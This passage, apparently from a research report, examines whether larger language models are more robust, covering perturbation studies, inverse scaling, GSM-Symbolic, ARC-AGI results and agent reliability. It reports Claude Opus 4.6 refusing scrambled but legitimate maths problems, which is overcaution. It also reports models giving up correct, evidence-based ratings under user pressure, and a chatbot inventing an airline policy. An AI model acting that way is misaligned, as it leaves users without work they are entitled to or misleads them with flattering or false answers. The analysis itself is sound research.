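| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion (17 billion) | 99% | 94% | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion (22 billion) | 99% | 96% | 0.97 |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion (41 billion) | 97% | 89% | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 685 billion (37 billion) | 98% | 92% | 0.94 |

The ratio more than triples from 3 to 109 billion parameters. It shows no upward trend above 109 billion, but each model was tested on 100 problems, so chance could explain the small differences among these larger models. The models also come from different developers, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

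### The same text in different tokens

Models within one family make a cleaner comparison. Software normally splits a given text into tokens in one fixed way, so a model might always see "time" as a single token, although it could also receive the word as "ti" and "me". In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 on prompts randomly split into such alternative tokens. MGSM is a set of mathematics problems in several languages, and MLQA is a test of answering questions about a passage. The last column below is calculated by multiplying the reported averages.

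| Test | Parameters | Normal accuracy | Relative loss | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 4 billion | 44.3% | 21.1% | 9.3 |
| MGSM | 8 billion | 45.9% | 19.9% | 9.2 |
| MGSM | 14 billion | 45.3% | 16.2% | 7.3 |
| MLQA | 4 billion | 47.6% | 14.6% | 7.0 |
| MLQA | 8 billion | 58.1% | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| MLQA | 14 billion | 65.3% | 10.8% | 7.1 |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that larger models are more robust, with diminishing returns. The relative losses on MLQA fit this conclusion, since the first increase in model size reduced them by 2.6 percentage points and the second by 1.2. On MGSM, however, the second increase brought the larger improvement.

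The choice of measure matters even more. On MLQA, unusual tokens lowered every model's score by about 7 points, and the relative loss shrank only because the scores without those tokens were higher. On MGSM, normal accuracy hardly changed while the loss fell by 2 points, which is better evidence that size itself made the model more robust.

Over six tests, unusual tokens reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 23.8% and that of Qwen3-8B by 11.4%. The two models are the same size, but whatever their developers did differently had a larger effect than going from 4 to 14 billion parameters did on either test in the table.

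Ghosh and Jyothi also trained Qwen3-8B further on questions split into tokens in many different ways. The best version raised accuracy on unusual tokens from 71.8% to 74.8% and normal accuracy from 78.3% to 81.8%. The relative loss stayed at about 8.6%, so the model did not become more robust by that measure.

### Disagreement from the user

A user can also disturb a model by insisting on a wrong answer. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested 19 models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters on 770 statements from two US government climate assessments. The models had to choose whether the assessments rated experts' confidence in each statement as very high, high, medium or low. In some prompts, the user said that several researchers disagreed and asked the model to rate the statement accordingly, always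 suggesting a rating from the far end of the scale.

Robustness didn't rise steadily with size. Google's Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters scored 54.2% whether or not the user disagreed. When the user disagreed, the versions with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters scored 0%, and the one with 12 billion scored 26.9%. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy when the user disagreed was 0% at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.4% at 7 billion and 36% at 32 billion.

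The smallest Gemma model probably wasn't robust in any useful sense. The experts rated 415 of the 770 statements "high", so a model that always chose that answer would score 53.9%. The smallest model scored 54.2% under both conditions, so it may have ignored the statement as well as the user. The next two sizes apparently could interpret what the user said, and their answers always followed it. Only the larger models sometimes gave their own assessment instead.

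Accuracy improved when the prompt also included the experts' evidence and the reasons for their rating. Qwen2.5-32B then scored 66.5% despite the user's claim, compared with 56.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Even with this information, the larger model got about a third of its answers wrong.

These tests don't clearly distinguish brittleness from instruction-following, because the user asks for a particular rating and developers train models to do what users ask. A larger model can become better at both following instructions and judging evidence, but its size doesn't determine which it will follow when the instructions and the evidence conflict.

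### A capacity effect across 21 models

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, approach the question from the opposite direction to Bubeck and Sellke. Instead of proving that small networks must be fragile, they prove an upper limit on how badly a simplified transformer can do when its tasks change. This transformer has a single layer and learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Its error satisfies

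$$R_\rho \le R_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

$R_0$ is the normal error, ρ is how far the tasks have shifted, d is the dimension of the inputs, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the width of an attention head, the part of a transformer that decides which earlier tokens to use. $C_1$ and $C_2$ don't depend on ρ, m or N. In the analysis, the largest shift the network can tolerate grows in proportion to √m, so quadrupling the width doubles it. In simulations, the exponent of m was 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5.

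Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 pretrained models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They put labeled examples in the prompt, made some of the labels wrong, and recorded the largest share of wrong labels at which a model still got 70% of new cases right. With eight examples, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters tolerated 44%, 51% and 59% wrong labels. But with four examples, the 3-billion model tolerated slightly more than the 7-billion one, 60% against 57%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having more layers, 36 instead of 28. In the Cerebras family, however, a deeper model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated less than one with 590 million, 20% against 30%.

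The high figures for Qwen2.5 are hard to interpret. Once more than half the labels are wrong, the examples favour the wrong rule, so a model that still answers correctly must be relying on what it learned in pretraining. Also, according to the description of the experiment, no more than 50% of the labels were wrong.

Tolerance of wrong labels correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.90. Some of that correlation comes from the definition, because a model that scores below 70% with correct labels can't tolerate any wrong ones. All the BLOOM and OPT models were in this group, and their tolerance was close to zero whatever their size.

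### Training against hostile inputs

Size alone offers little protection against people who search for inputs that make a model fail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models on classification tasks and found that, without safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust.

In adversarial training, developers add hostile inputs to the training data, together with the answers the model should give. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer of these examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each example takes more compute to process. If a model ten times larger needed half as many examples, for instance, training it would still take five times the compute.

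At every model size studied, extra compute helped attackers more than adversarial training helped defenders. The gap narrowed as models grew, and the study extrapolates from this trend to suggest that large, adversarially trained models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (Liu, de Rijke and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in much smaller networks, search models of 0.5 to 87 million parameters trained to match queries with documents. Robustness to hostile documents followed a noisy trend with model size, which became precise when the researchers added adversarial training.

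The models also improved smoothly on kinds of documents they hadn't been trained on, but more slowly than on familiar ones. Extra training data helped more with unfamiliar documents, while extra parameters helped more with familiar ones. Liu and colleagues think varied examples give a model more stable boundaries between relevant and irrelevant documents. On Chinese data, the fitted curves suggest that even an unlimited number of parameters would leave a loss of 0.96 on unfamiliar documents, compared with 0.07 on familiar ones. Inconsistent labels in the unfamiliar datasets may explain part of this difference.

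### When larger models did worse

In 2022 and 2023, researchers looked systematically for inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, with a top prize of $100,000. Entrants submitted sets of test questions and graphs showing how well GPT-3 models of different sizes answered them.

Many of the declines reversed at larger sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on eleven of the prize tasks, and on six of them performance fell with size and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, scaling became U-shaped or flat on every task that had shown inverse scaling. This may be because medium-sized models can detect a misleading cue that small models miss, but can't yet ignore it as large models do. The Gemma 3 results under user pressure are also U-shaped.

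Given this history, it isn't safe to assume that a decline will continue as models grow, or that every decline will reverse. Without help from the prompt, performance on five of the eleven tasks didn't become U-shaped at the sizes tested.

Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that earlier models often avoided a question, whereas larger models with more training to follow instructions tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. Wrong answers can therefore become more common even as accuracy rises. For example, a model might get 40 of 100 questions right, get 20 wrong and decline 40, while its successor gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and declines 5. The successor is more accurate overall, but only 63% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 67% for the earlier model.

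Zhou and colleagues compared models released between 2020 and 2023, before reasoning models, and most of the largest had also been trained on instructions or human ratings. Such training can reward a confident attempt over an admission of ignorance, but developers can also reward the opposite, so the result doesn't show that adding parameters makes models overconfident. The study also found that the larger and more heavily trained models gave steadier answers when the wording of a question changed.

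Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 115 of 1,485 problems (about 8%) from five standard tests, with models of up to 405 billion parameters. The share ranged from 3.9% of science and mathematics questions to 11.3% of yes-or-no reading questions. Smaller models' average advantage on these problems was large by statistical standards, but selecting problems on which they did better guarantees a large advantage, which would shrink somewhat on a second test. Requiring short answers reversed the ranking, which suggests that the larger models were often able to answer correctly but went wrong in longer responses.

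Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, as *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows on tasks built to elicit this effect. Developers now rely on computation per answer as well as model size, so the question of inverse scaling applies to both.

### Beyond what accuracy predicts

If a model becomes more robust only because it is better at the task, ordinary test scores already reflect the improvement. If size has a separate effect on robustness, a larger model should handle disturbances better than a smaller one that does equally well on normal questions.

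The planted arithmetic errors seem to show that larger models are more robust. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large were almost equally accurate after a correct start, at 96% and 97%, but an error reduced Llama's accuracy to 61% and Mistral's only to 89%. However, the problems were so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. A harder test would probably separate these two models, so their similar scores don't mean they are equally good at mathematics. MGSM avoids this ceiling because the three Qwen3 models got only about 45% of its problems right. Their losses fell from 9.3 to 7.3 points as model size increased, which is modest evidence of extra robustness from one family on one test.

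Under user pressure, however, two larger models were less robust than a much smaller one. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct confidence rating 52.9% and 50.5% of the time when the user expressed no opinion. When the user appealed to authority and the prompt contained no supporting evidence, their accuracy fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. The Gemma model with 270 million parameters started at about the same accuracy and lost none, a difference that neither accuracy nor size would have predicted.

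Larger models that are more accurate but no more robust still benefit users by making fewer errors. But developers choose models largely by their scores on ordinary tests, which would be enough if robustness followed accuracy closely. The results under user pressure show that it doesn't always, so developers also have to test for the kinds of disturbance that matter for their use.

### From billions to trillions

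Most of these measurements used models with far fewer than a trillion parameters. The largest model had 14 billion parameters in the tokenization comparison, 32 billion in the test of user pressure and 7 billion in the test with wrong labels. The exceptions are the 405-billion-parameter model in the study of short answers and some of the models that had to complete corrupted solutions.

Robustness to arithmetic errors can't keep rising by 0.194 with each tenfold increase in parameters into the trillions, because the maximum score is 1. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal put the score at about 0.415 for the smallest models. If that is the score at a billion parameters, a steady rise at this rate would reach 1 at about a trillion. The measured scores levelled off well before that. GPT-5.2, which they assumed to have 2 trillion parameters, scored 0.93, slightly below Llama 4 Scout's 0.95.

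GPT-5.2's parameter count is a guess. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal assigned 500 billion parameters to closed models they considered small, 1.2 trillion to medium ones and 2 trillion to large ones. They argue that errors in these guesses matter little on a logarithmic scale. That is reasonable for a comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model, but the guesses can't show how robustness changes between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

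Sparse models complicate the comparison further. The four models with published sizes above 100 billion parameters use only 17 to 41 billion for each token. In computation per token, they are closer to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 than their total sizes suggest. We can't tell from these results whether total or active parameters matter more for robustness.

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) compared OpenAI's ChatGPT-4, which they put at 1.5 trillion parameters, with ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They collected 1,200 judgments about whether sentences were grammatical and scored them for accuracy and stability. They concluded that size matters but that larger models still don't comprehend language as people do. The study can't isolate the effect of the extra parameters, because it covers only three models from two companies and ChatGPT-4's parameter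 count is unconfirmed.

A better test would be to train several models, ranging from a few billion to several trillion parameters, on the same text with the same methods, then test them all on the same questions, altered in the same ways. Few organizations besides the largest developers could afford it.

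## How models handle altered and unfamiliar problems

A model can answer a question correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it remembers a similar question, and its score on a familiar test doesn't show which. To find out, some researchers change details of a known problem that don't affect the method for solving it, which should lower the score only of a model that relies on memory. Others set kinds of problems that the model is unlikely to have practised. Both approaches can mislead, since a change may make a problem harder or ambiguous, and a new kind of problem becomes familiar once developers train models on it.

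### Five small kiwis

The best-known altered problems come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a paper written mostly by researchers at Apple. *GSM-Symbolic* alters problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the best models already scored about 95%. In one altered problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has.

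Small kiwis still count, so the solution is

$$2\times 44=88,\qquad 44+58+88=190$$

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, doubled 44 correctly but then took away the five small kiwis:

$$88-5=83,\qquad 44+58+83=185$$

Meta's Llama3-8B made the same mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on similar problems in which such a remark did call for subtraction. A stronger model, o1-preview, miscalculated a shopping bill. The items cost $291 at current prices, but the problem mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, and the model subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

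Some added clauses are less clearly irrelevant. One problem is to find how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer is $60, which ignores the donation. Both OpenAI models left out the donated items and got $39, and a careful person might do the same.

### New names, numbers and clauses

Mirzadeh's team turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made harder versions with further conditions that do matter, and versions with an irrelevant clause. These are the scores of seven of the 25 models:

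| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two further conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2b-it | 46% | 40.1% | 4.5% | 15.7% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89% | 82.5% | 53.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

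Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, and changing the numbers made a larger one. The drops in the third column could partly be due to chance. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that these drops would not be statistically significant under a test other researchers prefer. The drops in the last column are far too large to be due to chance.

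The spread between versions is informative too. Each set of 100 questions contained one version of every template, and Gemma2-9b's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of about 3 points. A model that solved some templates in every version and failed the others in every version would get the same score each time. If $p$ is now the share of a template's versions that a model solves, and the versions are independent, then the standard deviation $s$ gives the consistency measure from the first section:

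$$\text{average of }(2p-1)^2 = 1-4\times100\times s^2$$

This is about 0.64 for Gemma2-9b, the same as for the invented model B, whose mistakes could occur anywhere. It is about 0.86 for GPT-4o.

Size affected the Gemma2 and Phi-3 models differently. With the irrelevant clause added, the three Gemma2 models, from the smallest (2 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), kept 39%, 28% and 34% of their accuracy on the ordinary altered questions. The largest was better at arithmetic problems but no better at ignoring distractions. Phi-3-medium kept 36% and the smaller Phi-3-mini 22%, although they did about equally well without the clause. Small differences are weak evidence here, because several pairs of raw and instruction-trained models have identical scores to the decimal in the paper, which suggests copying errors.

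Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. They also suggested that more training data wouldn't help. They based this on Phi-3.5-mini, which trained on 10,000 questions with one added condition and got slightly better at those but worse at questions with two added conditions. A test of one small model on one kind of exercise is too little evidence for such a general conclusion. By the time they published, o1-preview scored 14 points above GPT-4o on questions with irrelevant clauses, probably because OpenAI had trained it to reason.

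### Altered problems since 2024

Later studies found the same kinds of failure, but not always in the same order of severity. In *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), larger models mostly ignored useless information, while nearly all models lost about 10% of their accuracy when only the numbers changed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined GSM-Symbolic on small open models and found several causes of failure. One model had trouble mainly with larger numbers and otherwise reasoned about as well as before. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B handled large numbers better but did worse on altered questions when the prompt had its original format, which suggests they relied on learned patterns. A single explanation, such as "they only match patterns", is therefore unlikely to fit all models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) notes that studies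 of irrelevant clauses had mostly recorded wrong answers without locating the failure inside the model.

Competition mathematics leaves more room for strong models to fail. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaced the numbers in competition problems and scored models under a strict rule, which gives credit only for solving every variant of a problem, and a lenient rule, which gives credit for each variant solved. On one set, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 86.8% to 73.7% under the strict rule and 82.3% under the lenient one. On another, it fell from 81.5% to 61.3% and 75.2%, respectively. The lenient score is the better test of memorization, because a model that had memorized the original answers would do worse on the variants on average. Most of DeepSeek's loss under the strict rule came from solving some variants of a problem and not others. Qwen2.5-MATH-7B, a model without reasoning training,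 lost 38.5% of its score on a third set even under the lenient rule, so memorization probably explains much more of its performance.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote the AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways that changed how they looked but not the mathematics. For example, they put "not not" before adjectives, reversed the order of the words, or alternated the letters of two problems. When a problem needed decoding, the prompt explained how, and a person could have done it with pen and paper.

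| Model | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's score fell mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate it. The refusals are weak evidence about how well it does mathematics, but a user with an oddly formatted problem would still get no answer.

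Even a model that did well overall could depend on the layout of the text. Gemini scored 99% when the text of the 2024 problems ran back and forth across a grid in rows, but 65% when the same text ran up and down in columns. With the same change, Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to about 1%.

The best models of early 2026 handled most of the disguises that made smaller open models fail, but these results don't show how much of the difference comes from size. The models had at most 32,000 tokens to decode and solve each problem, and an answer that ran over counted as wrong, so some of the failures may have come from running out of tokens.

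In a second experiment, Golikov and colleagues left the text intact and asked models to solve several unrelated problems in a row, with a limit of 128,000 tokens. All five open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they were given it alone. Their attention kept returning to the earlier problems, and greater size within that range evidently doesn't prevent this.

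### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

Limits on output were also central to an argument about puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, including several of the GSM-Symbolic researchers, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

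Shojaee and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an ordinary counterpart, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, both scored zero. Including the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't much change the size at which the models failed. The researchers concluded that reasoning models delay the failure but eventually reach the same fundamental limits.

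*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the test mistook limits on output length for failures of reasoning, because models sometimes stopped when a full list of moves would have been too long. This is right for the largest towers, since fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. But ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which a reasoning model can write. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment but asked for the solution in smaller steps. Models still had trouble at about eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation.

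The objection to River Crossing is more damaging because the original study counted unsolvable puzzles as failures. With room for three in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. When *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* left out the impossible cases, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Models can evidently solve some puzzles with long solutions more easily than others with short ones.

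The collapse itself also has a simpler explanation than a breakdown in reasoning. Suppose that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and that one wrong move spoils the answer. This is janus's calculation again, applied to disks:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

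The model's ability is the same in every row, but a graph of its scores would look like a collapse. Weaker models fail much sooner. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small ordinary model Qwen3-4B had to move seven disks. It put a large disk on a smaller one on its 23rd move and kept making illegal moves until it marked the task as finished at move 63.

Critics also asked why a model should list the moves when it could write a short program that prints them. A correct program shows that the model knows the procedure, so the original result is about carrying it out. The study still shows that reasoning models of mid-2025 couldn't reliably write out hundreds of exact steps, even when given the method. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and it would be sensible for them to use a computer.

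Writing code doesn't help when a model misunderstands the question. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026), having the model answer by writing a program was the least robust method on GSM-Symbolic's altered problems. Today's models can already do the arithmetic at this level, and running a program doesn't correct a misreading of the problem. For example, a program that subtracts the small kiwis when they should be counted will always return the wrong total, 185.

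### How an ARC puzzle works

Altered problems still resemble something in the training data. François Chollet, who views intelligence as efficient learning, designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 to avoid this resemblance. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains several blue outlines. In the second, the closed outlines are filled with yellow and those with a gap stay empty. Most people would work out this rule after seeing two such pairs.

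Such puzzles are hard to memorize. Each has its own rule and comes with too few examples for statistical learning. They need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. The official test puzzles are also private.

The puzzles' design worked for years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by brute-force search through hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024 but made little progress on the puzzles. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that models that don't reason step by step still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length, and when contest teams used test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights to each puzzle's examples before answering. Test-time training reached 53.5% in 2024.

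ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, kept the grid format but combined several rules in one puzzle. People take about five minutes on each, compared with 30 seconds for the original puzzles. A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with 24%, combining a network of only 4 billion parameters with synthetic practice puzzles and test-time training. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on the original set, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

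ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet helped to start, doubts that all this progress was general. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times, so that the model has practised on puzzles close to most of those in the private test. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* report cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received grids of numbers and, in its reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are ARC's colours, which weren't in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but it doesn't establish practice on millions of puzzles, because the colour code has been public since 2019.

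### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation built 135 small video games and kept 110 of them private. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a handful of possible actions. There are no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. The designers made the private games different from the public ones so that practice on the public ones would help less.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If $h$ is the number a typical successful person took to complete a level and $a$ the number the model took, the model earns roughly

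$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level. Twice as many actions as a person earn 25%, and ten times as many earn 1%. Later levels count for more, so someone who completes only the first of five levels, at human speed, gets 6.7% for the game. A low score can therefore hide some success. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games also needs care, because it means that at least two of ten first-time players finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

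At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. The foundation then revised the scoring, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. These are the best-known results since then on the private games that the foundation uses for commercial models:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
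| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| By October | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| By October | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

In his newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto thought it scandalous that a model could score over 90% on both earlier ARC tests but only 7.8% on games he found fairly easy. He noted that if the trend continued, models would reach a near-perfect score at the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra reached one sooner.

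### What a model can remember between moves

The last two rows describe the same model run in different harnesses. A harness is the software through which a model acts. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries over only the model's written notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it gets long.

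OpenAI had already found that the harness affects scores. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as much. This score can't be fairly compared with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private games, as some coverage did, because the public games are easier.

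Chollet rejects harnesses built for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that companies report them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. An early experiment shows why he objects to harnesses built for the test. Researchers at Duke University wrote one after seeing a few public games, in effect supplying the strategy themselves. The harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

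OpenAI's context management contains no strategy for the games, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence about the model than the Duke result was. Human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The standard score is still the right one for comparing companies, and it measures something useful, namely whether a model can decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

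| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With good memory, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to the score. Without good memory, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the amount of reasoning, and the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

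### General skill or practice

ARC Prize considers the gains largely real. It attributes Opus 5's score to better logical reasoning, and it found that Astra, with OpenAI's context management, needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Astra kept compact notes on the objects, their positions and its planned moves, using an algebraic shorthand it invented for each game. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands a game, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

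Opus 5 was also among the first models whose developers could have prepared for ARC-AGI-3, since the format became public in March. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with two other leading models, and its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on games of the same type, though he can't tell from the test what Anthropic trained the model on.

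Practice doesn't rule out general skill. A person who has played many puzzle games also learns the next one faster, and Astra solved private games that differ from the public ones by design. But the result doesn't show how far the skill extends beyond short, predictable games with a fixed goal. ARC Prize has the same reservation and doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. Efficiency also depends on the measure. Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

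### Why the gains can't be credited to size

The clearest reason it is risky to explain differences between models by their size is that one model's score can change greatly while its parameters stay the same. Astra's score rose from 17.5% to 99.9% when only its reasoning effort and what it could remember changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled in the same way.

These models are also hard to compare because several things changed at once and their parameter counts are secret. The earlier ARC tests, too, suggest that factors other than parameter count drove the improvement. Years of growth in pretraining raised scores on the original puzzles only a little, while reasoning and test-time training raised them quickly, and a network with a fortieth of GPT-3's parameters won the 2025 contest.

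These results don't show that a small network could match Astra. The context management that took Astra to 99.9% works only because the model writes reasoning worth keeping, and doing that may well require a large pretrained network. Nvidia's small network also had the advantage of practicing on puzzles made for one test, while Astra has to write code and answer medical questions as well.

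## How reliable deployed models are

A model that solves unfamiliar puzzles can still be a poor choice for unattended work, because most jobs take many steps and one bad step can spoil the result. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

### Small errors over many steps

Janus's calculation for a 100-token task also applies to an agent that must complete 100 independent steps. If its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, the share of jobs it finishes rises from 37% to 90%. Agents repair some of their mistakes, so the relevant error rate counts only the mistakes they don't fix.

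Failures also differ in how much damage they do. An agent that handles 10,000 refund requests with 99% accuracy gets about 100 wrong, which a company may accept if each error costs a few dollars. But a single error can cost much more. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

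Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper*, a blog post about their research, that agents working alone where the stakes are high need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate. Below that level, they think, it matters a great deal whether the failures are predictable.

### The price of fewer failures

If failures scale as training compute to the power −b, cutting them by a factor of r takes $r^{1/b}$ times as much compute. The two exponents below are illustrative, not measured.

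| Exponent | Compute to halve failures | Compute to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 10 times | About 2,150 times |
| −0.05 | About a million times | 10²⁰ times |

The 100-step agent needs roughly this tenfold cut in failure rate. If failure rate scales with compute at an exponent of −0.3, the cut would be extremely expensive, and at −0.05 it would be impossible. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent close to −0.05 for loss against compute, but the failure rate on a particular task can fall much faster than the loss.

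Under any power law, going from 99% to 99.9% reliability multiplies the compute needed by the same factor as going from 99.9% to 99.99%. Rabanser and colleagues likewise expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They don't think it makes sense to extend past scores in a straight line, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years.

### METR's time horizons

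METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures how the length of a task affects an agent's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

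$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

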